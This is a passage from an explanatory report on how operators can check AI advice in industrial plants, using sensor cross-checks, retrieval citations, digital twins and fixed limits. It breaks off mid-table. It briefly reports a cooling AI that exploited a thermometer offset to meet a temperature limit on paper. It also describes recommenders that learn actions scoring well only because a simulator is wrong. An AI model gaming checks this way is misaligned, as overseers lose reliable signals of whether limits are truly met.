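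heat-transfer coefficient = heat removed ÷ (tube area × average temperature difference between process fluid and water)

Suppose the difference is normally 40 °C. With the drifted thermometer it appears to be 44 °C, while the heat removed and the tube area stay the same. The calculated heat transfer coefficient therefore drops to 40/44, or 91% of normal. The tubes are clean and the 9% drop comes entirely from the thermometer's error, but to the operator it looks like separate evidence of fouling. The operator has to know which sensors feed a calculated value before using it as a check.

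A colleague in the plant can also read the vessel gauge or sample the feed. This is often the most convincing evidence, but walking to the gauge may take ten minutes and a laboratory analysis an hour, and the operator may not have that long.

### Balance checks and data reconciliation

Material that enters a vessel must either leave it or stay inside. Suppose a meter shows 100 tonnes an hour of feed entering a separator, and the meters on its two outlets show 60 and 30. Ten tonnes an hour are missing. If each meter has a standard error of 1 tonne an hour and their errors are independent, the standard error of the gap is:

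√(1² + 1² + 1²) ≈ 1.73

The gap is 10 ÷ 1.73, or nearly six standard errors, which random error would almost never produce. Either a meter or an assumption is badly wrong. For example, the separator may be leaking or filling up.

Data reconciliation is a method that adjusts the readings as little as possible so that they obey the balance. Tamhane and Mah (1985), in *Data Reconciliation and Gross Error Detection in Chemical Process Networks*, set it out as a weighted least-squares problem. For the separator, with independent errors, it becomes:

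choose *x* to minimise Σ (*yᵢ* − *xᵢ*)² / *σᵢ*², subject to *x*₁ = *x*₂ + *x*₃

Here *yᵢ* is a meter's reading, *xᵢ* its adjusted value and *σᵢ* its standard error, with the feed as number 1 and the outlets as 2 and 3. Dividing by *σᵢ*² makes it costly to move an accurate meter, so the inaccurate ones move most. With a single balance, the solution shares out the gap in proportion to *σᵢ*². These three meters are equally accurate, so each moves by a third of the gap:

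- Feed: 100 − 3⅓ = 96⅔
- Outlets: 60 + 3⅓ = 63⅓ and 30 + 3⅓ = 33⅓

The reconciled figures balance, and they are better estimates than the raw readings when the errors are only random, but they can be worse when one meter is badly wrong. If the true flows are 90, 60 and 30, the raw readings are off by 10 tonnes in total, all in the feed meter. The reconciled figures are off by 13⅓ tonnes in total, because the method adjusts two accurate readings to fit the inaccurate one. Engineers call a fault like the feed meter's a gross error, and they generally check for one before they use the reconciled figures.

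An AI optimiser given reconciled data may therefore be using numbers that are consistent but wrong. A screen that shows raw and adjusted readings side by side lets the operator see when the software has changed a reading by more than three times the meter's standard error, as it did here.

Finding the faulty meter takes more than one balance. Tamhane and Mah describe a test of the overall fit, and point out that it can detect an error without locating it. Engineers can then leave out one meter at a time and check whether the remaining readings balance. This doesn't work on the separator alone, because any two of its readings are consistent with some value for the third. But suppose the stream metered at 30 then passes through a second meter, which reads 40. Leaving out the 30 makes everything fit, because 100 = 60 + 40, and leaving out any other meter does not, so the meter reading 30 is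 probably the faulty one. Tamhane and Mah warn that when several meters may be faulty, the group whose removal gives the best fit may include working meters and miss faulty ones.

Balance checks also miss small errors. At the separator, random error alone would produce a gap of up to about 3.4 tonnes 95% of the time, so a feed meter reading 3% too high could go unnoticed. Greg Stanley and Associates describe an early simulation in which a test on individual balances appeared to work for errors of 20% or more. Balance checks also can't test a meter that no balance includes.

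### The level reading at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's Texas City refinery restarted a distillation tower after maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into it for more than three hours while almost none flowed out. The tower overflowed, and the explosion that followed killed 15 people and injured 180. The operators relied on a false input much as an AI model would, although the refinery had no AI adviser. The US Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) describes what the operators could see.

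The tower was 52 metres tall, but its level transmitter covered only part of the bottom 2.7 metres. About 15 minutes before the explosion, the display showed the liquid at 2.4 metres and falling, when it was actually at 48 metres.

The transmitter measured how strongly the liquid buoyed up a submerged body, so its reading depended on the liquid's density. Its calibration assumed a density 0.8 times that of water, but the hot liquid's density was about 0.55 times that of water. The calibration data sheet dated from 1975, when the tower was used in a different process. Once liquid covered the whole body, more liquid could not raise the reading. Heating made the liquid lighter, so the reading fell as the tower filled. The false reading looked right to the operator, who expected the level to fall as the tower warmed up.

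Other evidence was available in principle:

| Check | Why it did not expose the error |
|---|---|
| High-level alarm on the same transmitter | It had been active since the night, which was usual during a startup |
| Separate high-level alarm | Its worn parts had jammed, and the operator took its silence as confirmation |
| Sight glass, a window for seeing the level | Residue had made it unreadable for years, so the operator didn't ask anyone to look |
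| Tower pressure | It rose, but the crew blamed overheating, as in earlier startups |
| Flow in against flow out | The two readings were on different screens, and no display calculated the balance |

The flow balance could have exposed the false level even though one of its meters was wrong. At 10:10 a.m., 20,000 barrels a day were entering the tower. The outflow meter showed 4,100, although the operator had closed the valve and probably nothing was flowing. Anyone who accepted both readings would still have found a surplus of 15,900 barrels a day, or more than 100 cubic metres an hour. The tower could not be gaining that much liquid while its level fell. The startup procedure did not tell the operator to calculate a balance or explain how. The CSB notes that operators at Milford Haven in 1994 also lacked a calculated balance.

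An AI assistant that received only the level reading would have made the same mistake as the operator. So would a second assistant that checked the first against the same transmitter, because catching the error requires data from a different instrument.

People also need to know whether a separate instrument works. The separate alarm should have sounded during the night, when the level passed its trigger point, but the staff didn't know the trigger point, so they didn't notice the failure. A third alarm, on the vessel that caught liquid released from the tower, had a hole in its float. Technicians tested it every six months by pushing the float up with a metal rod, which sets off the alarm even if the float is too damaged to rise with the liquid. Testing it by raising the liquid level would have revealed the hole.

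### How a language-model assistant finds an answer

Operators and engineers can also check a recommendation against procedures, equipment data sheets and maintenance records. A plant may have thousands of these, and a language-model assistant can search them in seconds. It usually does so by retrieval-augmented generation, which *Enhancing Large Language Models with Retrieval Augmented Generation for Software Testing* (2026) and *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* (2026) describe in similar terms:

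1. Software divides the documents into passages and converts each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. When someone asks a question, the software looks for the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's.
3. It gives the language model the question together with those passages.
4. The model writes an answer piece by piece, each piece depending on the question, the passages and the text so far.

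In symbols:

P(answer | question) = P(passages | question) × P(answer | question, passages)

The answer can therefore go wrong in the search or in the writing. If the search finds the right passage 90% of the time, and the model then answers correctly 95% of the time, about 86% of answers will be correct and based on the right passage. A plant's internal documents are far from the model's training data, and *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, reports that a well-trained search component can greatly reduce invented content, particularly on such subjects.

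Retrieval doesn't eliminate the problem. According to *SoK* (2026), another survey, legal research tools that used retrieval still gave invented or false content in up to 33% of cases, contrary to their suppliers' claims. Retrieved passages may be on the right topic but lack the needed fact, or they may contradict each other. Models also tend to miss facts in the middle of a long text. If an assistant searches several times before answering, a false statement from one round can influence the next.

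### Four ways the answer can fail

Suppose the operator at the hot reactor asks the assistant how much water the cooling pump can deliver. The limit has been 45 cubic metres an hour since last week's repair, but the assistant answers 50, which would make the recommended 46 look safe.

The assistant may have invented the figure. This is the easiest failure to discover if the assistant has to give a source, because no document contains the figure.

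The assistant may instead cite a real page that doesn't support the answer, such as a page about a different pump. Software that repairs answers can also cause this error. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a program that replaced an unsupported claim about a restaurant's ambience with a sentence about its menu. The new sentence came from the source but had nothing to do with the claim. A reader who only checks that a link works will miss this kind of error.

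The document may also be out of date. If the model correctly copies 50 from a data sheet written before the repair, the link works and the passage supports the answer, but the answer is still wrong.

Finally, the relevant document may be missing. If the repair report is still in an engineer's inbox, the assistant can't find it and has no evidence that the old data sheet is out of date. Similarly, at Texas City, paper data sheets for instruments were kept in an engineer's office, and the technicians who calibrated the instruments did not usually get them.

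Even a current, complete record can be false. Texas City's maintenance system contained several closed work orders for the broken level alarm, although maintenance workers told the CSB that nobody had finished the repairs. One order showed no labour or materials. A supervisor had also initialled the alarm checks as complete when most had not taken place. An assistant searching those records could have reported, with accurate quotations and working links, that the alarm was repaired and tested, and only a test of the alarm itself would have shown otherwise.

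The 33% figure comes from the legal field, and the rate for pump manuals and shift logs could be higher or lower. Published rates also depend heavily on who judges the answers. In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, three language models judged the same repair method. Depending on the judge, the method cut the share of answers with unsupported content by 28, 21 or 1.5 percentage points, and a supplier could truthfully advertise any of these numbers.

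A plant can get a more useful figure by asking the assistant questions about the plant's own documents and having people who know the equipment check the answers. They need to check a fair number, because even if 100 randomly chosen answers are all correct, the true error rate could still be about 3%. At that rate, the chance of getting 100 correct answers is roughly 5% (0.97¹⁰⁰).

### What the screen should show

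Some simple additions to the answer make these failures easier to catch.

| What the assistant shows | What the operator can check | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| A link that opens at the exact passage | Whether the passage supports the answer | Whether a newer document contradicts it |
| Each quoted reading with its sensor and time | Whether it matches the live display and is recent | Whether the sensor is right |
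| The document's version and approval date | Whether it predates a repair or other change | A change that nobody has written down |
| The collections searched and when each was last updated | Whether last week's maintenance reports were included | A document that nobody filed |

The time matters because a correct reading can mislead once it is old. "Reactor 4 °C above target at 14:05" is a poor reason to add cooling at 14:40. The version matters most when the operator knows about a change. Someone who remembers the pump repair will distrust a data sheet from 2019, but someone who was on holiday during the repair may not. It would be safer for the software to compare the dates and warn the operator when a repair is more recent than the data sheet.

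For questions that come up often, the plant can replace the search with a fixed link to the relevant procedure. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, built a simulated formaldehyde plant whose screen lists alarms by plant section and shows the written steps for the selected alarm. A fixed link can still lead to an outdated procedure, but it can't pick the wrong alarm's procedure or invent a step. Putting instructions on a screen does not automatically make them more helpful, though. In the study, 92 people tried four combinations of alarms and procedures, and the group with prioritised alarms and paper procedures rated the procedures slightly higher on average than the other groups did.

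### A chatbot compared with a dashboard

Language-model assistants can also fetch measurements. Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) tested whether this helps in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, an experiment with 134 managers from manufacturing and related industries. Some managers used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and the others used a dashboard of charts and filters. Both tools drew on the same year of simulated machine signals, alarms and maintenance records. Every manager did three tasks in order of difficulty, starting with finding the day of lowest consumption.

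| Task | Accuracy, chatbot | Accuracy, dashboard | Time, chatbot | Time, dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 93.3% | 85.7% | 81 s | 118 s |
| Middle | 86.6% | 82.7% | 209 s | 181 s |
| Hardest | 47.0% | 50.2% | 380 s | 339 s |

The chatbot was clearly faster on the easiest task, but the time differences on the other two could be chance. The accuracy results are less clear. The paper gives a range of 1.9 to 13.4 points for the chatbot's accuracy lead on the easiest task, but its discussion describes none of the single-task differences as statistically significant. The accuracy lead shrank from the easiest task to the hardest by more than chance would explain.

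Managers also found the chatbot less demanding than the dashboard, although this advantage narrowed as the tasks became harder. Figliè and colleagues suggest this is because a dashboard keeps many figures in view at once, whereas chatbot users have to remember earlier answers or scroll back to them. That seems plausible, but the experiment did not isolate the reason. The harder tasks had no single correct answer, so "accuracy" there means agreement with the researchers' scoring rules. One of the researchers holds a senior position at Zerynth, the company whose analytics platform inspired parts of the dashboard.

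Managers with the chatbot were no more willing than those with the dashboard to base a decision on their tool alone, but they were more willing to rely on it after verifying its output with another analytical tool. These were stated intentions, and the experiment included no deliberate errors to test whether managers would catch them.

A plant could have the chatbot open the relevant chart alongside its answer. The operator could then see at once if the chatbot had misquoted a number. But the chart and the answer would use data from the same database, so if a thermometer had drifted, both would be wrong.

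### Written explanations and the evidence itself

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, studied what people do when they can open an AI system's sources. They showed 208 people without special expertise eight claims each from fact-checking websites. An AI system gave a true-or-false verdict on each claim, with its certainty as a percentage. Four of the verdicts were wrong. Participants had five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research.

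All participants could open two evidence documents in the same window. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to see one of three texts beside the verdict: an explanation of the verdict, an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, or just a restatement of the verdict and percentage.

| | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts used | 76.1% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
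| Wrong verdicts used | 39.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |
| Participants who opened all the evidence | 57% | 55% | 83% |

The explanations made no clear difference to which verdicts people used, but they made people less likely to open all the evidence. Across all groups, people said they had used the evidence in 68% of their decisions, more often than any other source of information.

Every group had the evidence, so the study can't show how much the evidence improved decisions. People used more than a third of the wrong verdicts even though the documents were one click away. However, 64% of people opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, only 10–28% followed links to outside sources. The tasks differed, so convenience may not explain the whole gap, but the gap is a good reason to show the passage about the pump next to the answer instead of linking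 to a 300-page manual.

The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and participants looked for other signs of reliability. Some trusted evidence more when it contained statistics. Plant documents are full of precise figures, and an outdated pump limit looks as precise as a current one. Participants who trusted the AI more also used the evidence less, so plant operators who trust an AI too much could be the least likely to check its recommendations.

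### Which errors these checks expose at the hot reactor

Measurements and documents expose different errors in the advice to raise the cooling water flow to 46 cubic metres an hour.

| Error | Measurements | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| The temperature sensor has drifted | A second thermometer or the vessel gauge exposes it | A calibration record may show that a check is overdue |
| Stronger feed is heating the reactor, and the tubes are clean | The cooling water warms by more than its usual 10 °C, and a feed sample can confirm the cause | Delivery records show a new batch, and cleaning records may make fouling unlikely |
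| The extra water will cool the reactor less than predicted | Nothing until after the change | Logs of earlier flow increases with dirty tubes allow a rough comparison |
| The pump must not exceed 45 | Nothing before the change | The repair report gives the limit, if someone has filed it |
| The neighbouring unit needs the water more | Low pressure in the shared supply may show a shortage, but not who should get the water | The production plan may set the priority |

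The wrong diagnosis, the hardest error to catch with explanations of the model, is now one of the easier ones. The operator can compare the two water temperatures and look up the latest feed delivery while a colleague takes a sample.

An operator with eight minutes can't do every check in the table, and should start with quick ones that could rule out the recommendation. Reading the second thermometer takes seconds, and if it shows the reactor on target, there is no reason to add water. Finding the pump limit takes perhaps a minute, and that limit rules out 46 cubic metres an hour even if the diagnosis is right. The forecast of how the plant will behave at 46 is harder to check, because today's readings and last month's records describe it running at 40.

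## Checking the consequences: simulation and fixed limits

A simulation can predict how the hot reactor would behave at 46 cubic metres an hour before anyone makes the change. Fixed limits block certain changes even when the simulation predicts a good result.

A digital twin is a simulation of a specific plant or machine that software keeps up to date with measurements. Engineers may still have the simulation they used to design the reactor, but it represents the reactor with clean tubes and a new pump. *From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, in which a twin must also send data back to the plant automatically. An operator checking a recommendation only needs data to flow from the plant to the simulation.

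### A what-if run on the hot reactor

A real twin would calculate flows of heat and material throughout the reactor. One equation is enough to show how the check works:

*T*(*t*) = *T*₀ − *g* × Δ*F* × (1 − e^(−*t*/*τ*))

*T*(*t*) is how far the reactor's temperature is above its target, *t* minutes after the change, and *T*₀ is that difference now. Δ*F* is the increase in water flow, and *g* is the cooling that each extra cubic metre an hour eventually produces. With *τ* at 4 minutes, 63% of the effect has arrived after 4 minutes and 95% after 12.

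1. **Load the current state.** The twin takes in the latest readings: 4 °C above target, a water flow of 40, and the present feed rate.
2. **Apply the change to a copy.** The software runs the twin once at 46 and once at 40. It needs the second run because the reactor might cool down, or heat up further, without any change.
3. **Compare the two paths.** With clean tubes, *g* is 0.7 °C. After 12 minutes the extra water has removed 0.7 × 6 × 0.95 = 4.0 °C, so the reactor is back on target, as the assistant predicted.
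4. **Vary what is uncertain.** Heavy deposits might halve *g* to 0.35. If the real cause is stronger feed, the reactor might heat up by another 2 °C.
5. **Show the margin to each limit.** The pump must not deliver more than 45.

The operator can also try other plans. Suppose that cutting the feed by 5% cools the reactor by 2 °C within 12 minutes.

| Degrees above target after 12 minutes | Stay at 40 | Raise to 45 | Raise to 46 | Raise to 44 and cut feed by 5% |
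|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water cools as well as with clean tubes | 4.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 | −0.7 |
| Heavy deposits halve the effect | 4.0 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| Clean tubes, but stronger feed adds 2 °C | 6.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Margin to the pump's limit | 5 | 0 | Exceeded by 1 | 1 |

The assistant's message contained only the 0.0 in the first row. The plan in the last column never reaches the target exactly, but it stays within 1.3 °C in every case and spares the pump. It also reduces production somewhat, which the operator may not have the authority to accept.

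The operator can still use the predicted paths after making the change. Raising the flow to 45 should cool the reactor by 2.2 °C in the first four minutes if the water cools as well as it does with clean tubes, but by only 1.1 °C if deposits are heavy. After four minutes, the operator can see which path the reactor is following. A counterfactual explanation doesn't allow this check, because it describes the model rather than the plant.

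### How engineers find out whether a twin is accurate

Engineers can test the twin on an earlier flow increase. They load the readings from just before the increase, have the twin predict the next 12 minutes, and compare the prediction with what happened. They should choose episodes that were not used to build the twin. If all of those episodes had clean tubes and flows between 38 and 42, a good result is weak evidence that the twin will be accurate with dirty tubes and a flow of 46.

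A model can also predict the plant well on average and still be useless for what-if runs. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes this problem in a project to build AI to run the cooling plants of large buildings. The researchers had no accurate simulator, so they trained neural networks on records from the existing rule-based controller, which had kept many settings the same. The networks learned to predict energy use from the other readings, and their predictions often didn't change at all when the researchers altered a setting. Their average error was still small because the settings had hardly varied in the records.

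The researchers found the fault by testing the networks against known facts about the plant. For example, two chillers (the machines that cool the water) use more energy than one when demand is low, and less when it is high. They collected a few dozen such relationships and checked whether the predictions followed them. They used the combined score as their main criterion for putting a new model into service, and accepted some models with a larger average error because these predicted the effects of actions better. They also stopped training on the old controller's records, although these were about ten times as plentiful as data from periods when the AI had tried different settings.

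An engineer can test the reactor's twin in the same way, by raising the flow by one cubic metre an hour and changing nothing else. The predicted temperature should fall, but by less when the twin's tubes are dirty.

A twin that passes its tests won't stay accurate. In the buildings that Luo and colleagues studied, deposits made the chillers less efficient over months and years, and cleaning restored their efficiency at once. Thermometer readings drifted, then jumped when someone recalibrated the thermometers. So a plant should repeat the tests regularly, and always after a repair or a cleaning.

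### When the twin repeats the mistake

If the reactor's thermometer has drifted and reads 4 °C too high, the twin starts every row of the table from the same false reading the assistant used. It then predicts a smooth return to target while the real reactor ends up too cold. If nobody has entered the pump's new limit of 45, the twin may show 46 as comfortably safe.

Suppose 10 of 100 recommendations are wrong, and the twin catches 90% of the errors whose causes it doesn't share. If the twin and the assistant share no causes of error, an average of one wrong recommendation gets through. But suppose six of the 10 errors come from something both of them use, such as the thermometer or an assumption that the tubes are clean. The twin misses all six, plus an average of 0.4 of the other four, so an average of 6.4 get through. An operator who knows only the 90% figure will trust the twin far too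 much.

The problem is worst when developers train the recommender inside the simulator by reinforcement learning, since it can learn actions that score well only because the simulator is wrong. Testing the recommender in the same simulator will give those actions the same high scores. The six months in which operators at ENEOS Materials tried the model's advice on the real tower were therefore an important separate test.

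Plants can reduce the overlap by building the twin from physical equations, connecting it to the second thermometer, and having different people enter its limits. Some overlap will remain because both systems model the same plant and often rely on the same engineers' knowledge.

### Fixed limits

Limits on settings are the simplest. Besides keeping the reactor's water flow between 36 and 45 cubic metres an hour, engineers might let it change by at most 2 cubic metres an hour each minute. Software can enforce both limits with certainty by comparing numbers. With the limit on speed, a change from 40 to 45 takes at least two and a half minutes. The change may still be wrong, but someone may notice a problem in that time. Limiting how quickly settings change can also protect equipment. Luo and colleagues had a rule to stop chillers from switching on and off more than once every two hours.

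Limits on outcomes are harder to enforce, because someone or something has to predict the outcome. The buildings' AI had to respect 59 limits on settings and 24 on outcomes such as water temperature. Every five minutes, it generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfied the first kind. It then kept a combination only if, for each limited outcome:

*μ* + *α* × *σ* ≤ *u*

Here *u* is the limit, *μ* is the average prediction of ten neural networks, *σ* measures how much they disagree, and *α* was 1. Suppose the water must stay at or below 45 °F (about 7 °C) and the average prediction is 44.6 °F. If the disagreement is 0.2 °F, the total is 44.8 °F and the combination passes, but if it is 0.6 °F, the total is 45.2 °F and the software rejects the combination. This leaves a wider safety margin in unfamiliar conditions, but the ten networks learned from the same data, so their predictions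 can be close together and still be wrong.

The software usually chose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use. In about 5% of cases, it tried a promising but less certain one in order to learn. A person watching might reasonably have mistaken these experiments for errors.

The ordinary rule-based controller took over when no combination passed or when the AI broke a limit by more than a tolerable amount. Staff could also switch the AI off, and someone then had to switch it back on by hand. Returning to the ordinary controller is only as safe as that controller is, so engineers have to keep it in working order even if it runs for only a few hours a year.

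The independent safety instrumented system might stop the hot reactor's feed at 15 °C above target, but it can fail too. Suppose it fails once in every 100 times the reactor reaches that limit. If the reactor reaches it once in ten years, it overheats dangerously about once in 1,000 years. If bad AI advice pushes it there once a year, dangerous overheating becomes ten times as frequent, even though the safety system hasn't changed. A plant therefore shouldn't accept careless advice because it expects the safety system to prevent the worst outcomes.

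### "Within limits" and "correct"

Every flow from 36 to 45 is within the reactor's limits, but most of those flows are wrong on any given day, and an operator can't tell which ones from the limits.

The limits also apply to measurements, which may be inaccurate. In one case Luo and colleagues describe, the temperature of the shared water supply had to stay at or below 45 °F, but the thermometer inside a chiller read 2 °F higher than the one on the shared pipe. The AI learned to set the chiller to 47 °F, which gave a reading of exactly 45 °F on the shared pipe. An operator who knew the limit might have rejected a setting of 47 °F, even though it complied with the limit. If the thermometer on the shared pipe had been the faulty one, the water would have been too warm even though every check passed.

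| Error at the hot reactor | What-if run | Fixed limits |
|---|---|---|
| The temperature sensor has drifted | Repeats the error if it starts from the same reading | Don't detect it |
| Stronger feed is heating the reactor, and the tubes are clean | Helps only if someone also simulates stronger feed | Don't detect it |
| The extra water will cool the reactor less than predicted | Exposes the error if the twin includes the deposits | Don't detect it |
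| The pump must not exceed 45 | Shows the breach if someone has entered the limit | Block 46 if someone has entered the limit |
| The neighbouring unit needs the water more | Shows a shortage only if the twin includes that unit | Help only if someone has set a limit on the shared supply |

Simulation is the strongest tool for catching the third error, which neither explanations of the model nor current measurements could reveal in advance. Its usefulness for the other errors depends on what people have put into the simulation.

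### Google's data centres

Google's data centres are the best-known case of a company replacing human approval with fixed limits. Cooling them takes a lot of electricity. From 2016, an AI system recommended settings for fans, ventilation and other equipment, and staff decided whether to apply them. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced that this had cut the cooling bill by 40%.

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that operators said they had learned useful practices from the system, such as spreading the load over more machines, but that following its advice took too much effort and supervision. They asked whether they could get similar savings without carrying out the advice by hand.

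In August 2018, Google announced that the AI was directly controlling the cooling at several data centres. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reported the change as the first of its kind on this scale. Every five minutes, the software collects readings from thousands of sensors, predicts the effects of possible actions and discards those with low-confidence predictions. It checks the best remaining action against limits the operators wrote, and the data centre's control system then checks it again against a separate list. If the AI breaks a limit, control passes smoothly to the ordinary rules. Operators can also take over at any time.

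The second check would catch a fault in the AI software or a corrupted message, but not a hazard missing from both lists.

Gamble and Gao report that the improvement over past performance grew from 12% to about 30% in nine months. They had confined the AI to a narrow range of settings, accepting smaller savings. A comparison with past performance can't fully separate the AI's effect from other changes at the data centres. They also don't report how often the limits blocked an action or an operator stepped in.

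The later trials by Luo and colleagues were better controlled. They took place at a university cooling plant and at a complex with shops, flats and a clinic, and lasted three months each. The AI and the ordinary controller ran the plant on alternate days, and the researchers compared hours with similar weather and demand. Engineers had tuned the ordinary controller beforehand, but the AI still used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. The two controllers kept within the limits on outcomes about equally often.

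Writing the limits was hard. Facility managers had never had to express them as exact inequalities. Some limits contradicted each other, which left the AI with no permitted action. Others were so tight that the ordinary controller broke them too. The team found several of these faults by comparing the AI's decisions with the ordinary controller's and then asking the cooling experts which limits were necessary.

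*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts the experiments in the two buildings as field evidence, but not as a lasting, widespread rollout. It doesn't count the data centres as confirmed cases, because it found no primary public source establishing that they use reinforcement learning rather than predictive control. Luo and colleagues describe their algorithm as similar to the one in the data centres. The label makes little difference to the staff, because the systems in the buildings and the data centres both predict outcomes, discard settings that break a limit and choose among the rest.

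### Testing a language model's advice in a simulator

Researchers have since put simulators between language models and plants. Vyas and colleagues tested a fault-response system in which one language model chooses a safe target state and another proposes settings. A simulator applies the settings to a copy of the faulty plant, and ordinary code checks the limits and the recovery time. If the proposal fails, the model gets the reasons and tries again. After five retries, a fixed fallback policy takes over. The system has no human approval step, but a plant could run the same test before a recommendation reaches the operator's screen.

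One of their test plants was a simulated reactor with cooling, much like the hot reactor. They used two small OpenAI models that were outdated by 2026, and ran each fault ten times.

| Fault | Successful runs, GPT-4.1-mini | Successful runs, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Deposits reduce cooling | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Weakened pump | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Cooling valve stuck almost closed | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

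A run succeeded if the model found settings that passed the test within the retry limit. In most of the failed runs, therefore, the test kept bad settings away from the plant. Runs took less than a minute on average, which would fit into the eight minutes an operator has.

With the deposits, the cooling rose towards its maximum while the reactor kept getting hotter, and the system recovered by reducing the feed. The simulator could show that more water was the wrong remedy.

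However, the software received the diagnosis from a separate monitoring system. Vyas and colleagues assumed that the twin matched the plant, and they point out that a twin can test actions only against faults someone has modelled in advance. At the hot reactor, such a test would try the extra water on fouled tubes because the diagnosis was fouling. Someone would have to ask for a second run with clean tubes and stronger feed.

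In *Leveraging LLM Agents and Digital Twins for Fault Handling in Process Plants*, Gill, Vyas and colleagues (2025) tested an earlier version on a clogged pipe. GPT-4o got all 15 actions right when it had a plain-text description of the plant. Their design hands control to a safety system if no action passes, but their published test program instead sends the rejected action to the plant when the retries run out. The plant was simulated, so no harm could result, but anyone buying such a system should find out what it does when no action passes.

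Retries weaken the test. Suppose a simulator wrongly passes 5% of bad plans. If a model submits ten different bad plans, and the simulator's errors on them are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. An operator who sees only "passed simulation" can't tell whether the plan passed on the first attempt or the tenth, so the screen should show the number of attempts.

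### Assistants for power grids

Power-grid engineers have long worked this way without AI. When a line is overloaded, they think of possible remedies and verify them in a simulation before acting, as Mussi and colleagues describe. The grid must stay within its limits both now and if any single line or generator fails. Automated assistants that propose the remedies are still rare.

Mansutti, Pomarico and colleagues (2026), in *RestoreBench*, measured how much a simulator helps language models with a related task. The models received simulated grids for which the standard calculation of voltages and power flows found no solution, because the grid lacked the reactive power that holds up its voltage. They had to find a remedy by adjusting generators, transformers and other devices. In one arrangement, a model had to submit its whole plan without feedback. In the other, it could try each step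 in the simulator first. These are results for 46 cases on the smaller of two grids:

| Model | Solved without feedback | Solved with the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.6% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 50.0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.8% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 30.4% | 63.0% |

The typical time for GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 59 to 93 seconds. Each model tried each case only once per arrangement, so small differences may be due to chance, but a rise from about half of the 46 cases to all of them is not. DeepSeek V3.2 often failed because it didn't submit its answer in the required form.

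Here, a plan counted as "solved" if the calculation found a solution and the generators and other devices stayed within their limits. The researchers deliberately left voltages out of this test and reported them separately, so a plan could be "solved" while parts of the grid were outside the normal range of 5% above or below the standard voltage. An operator who saw only the word "solved" could easily assume that the voltages were fine. A similar tool in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) checks voltages and line loading after each action, and continues until no violations remain or it runs out of attempts.

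GridOptions is already in a real control room. It recommends ways to relieve overloaded lines by switching connections in the grid, up to a day ahead (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, *GridOptions Tool*). Several of its developers work for TenneT, a Dutch grid operator. The tool offers several plans with their advantages and disadvantages, and people carry out the one they choose. *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues, 2026) lists criteria that grid operators use for such plans, including how heavily the worst-affected line would be loaded after a failure elsewhere and how many switching actions the plan needs. An operator can use these figures to weigh a plan with more safety margin against one that is simpler to carry out.

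Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, note that GridOptions still lacks measures of uncertainty and robustness. Operators also can't enter their own plan and compare it with the recommended ones. This second gap may matter more for oversight, because operators who can compare the tool's plans only with each other have no way to discover a better plan that the tool missed.

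Language models could make such tests easier to run. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (Picault and Goubet, 2026) proposes an assistant that operates several grid simulators, so trainees can explore the grid without mastering each program. But a trainee who has never set up a simulation may not notice when the assistant has set one up wrongly.

### Should limits replace approval?

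There is a strong case for letting limits replace human approval of routine changes, and Google's operators themselves asked for that change. A system that adjusts a plant every five minutes produces 288 recommendations a day. Checking them at one minute each would take nearly five hours, and the operator still couldn't examine the thousands of alternatives the software rejected. Limits apply equally at any hour and don't delay useful corrections.

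The main objection to fixed limits is that they cover only the hazards someone foresaw. Luo and colleagues found that a facility manager could easily see when something was wrong, but nobody could list every such situation in advance. At the hot reactor, limits of 36 to 45 would allow a flow of 44 during a water shortage at the neighbouring unit, but an operator who had just heard about the shortage would refuse it.

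But that operator has to be paying attention, and a person who approves 288 changes a day probably isn't. It seems better to rely on the limits alone for changes that stay within the range where the plant often runs, show their effect quickly and are easy to undo. The operator can then review the remaining changes and regularly compare what the AI does with what the ordinary controller would have done. When someone spots a hazard that the limits missed, engineers can add a limit for it, such as a minimum pressure in the shared water supply. The hazard will still get past the limits the first time, so a plant should be slower to stop requiring approval where a single mistake could injure someone or destroy equipment.

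## Confidence scores and past accuracy

Software often gives a confidence score ("fouling, 90%") or a past accuracy figure with its advice. These numbers describe how reliable the system is over many cases. They can help the operator decide how much checking today's advice needs, but they can't show that it is right.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated if events happen about as often as its probabilities imply. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) calls this a common minimum goal for models that assist people. Suppose the reactor's assistant has diagnosed fouling 150 times, and the maintenance crew opened the heat exchanger each time.

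| Stated chance of fouling | Diagnoses | Tubes really dirty | Actual rate |
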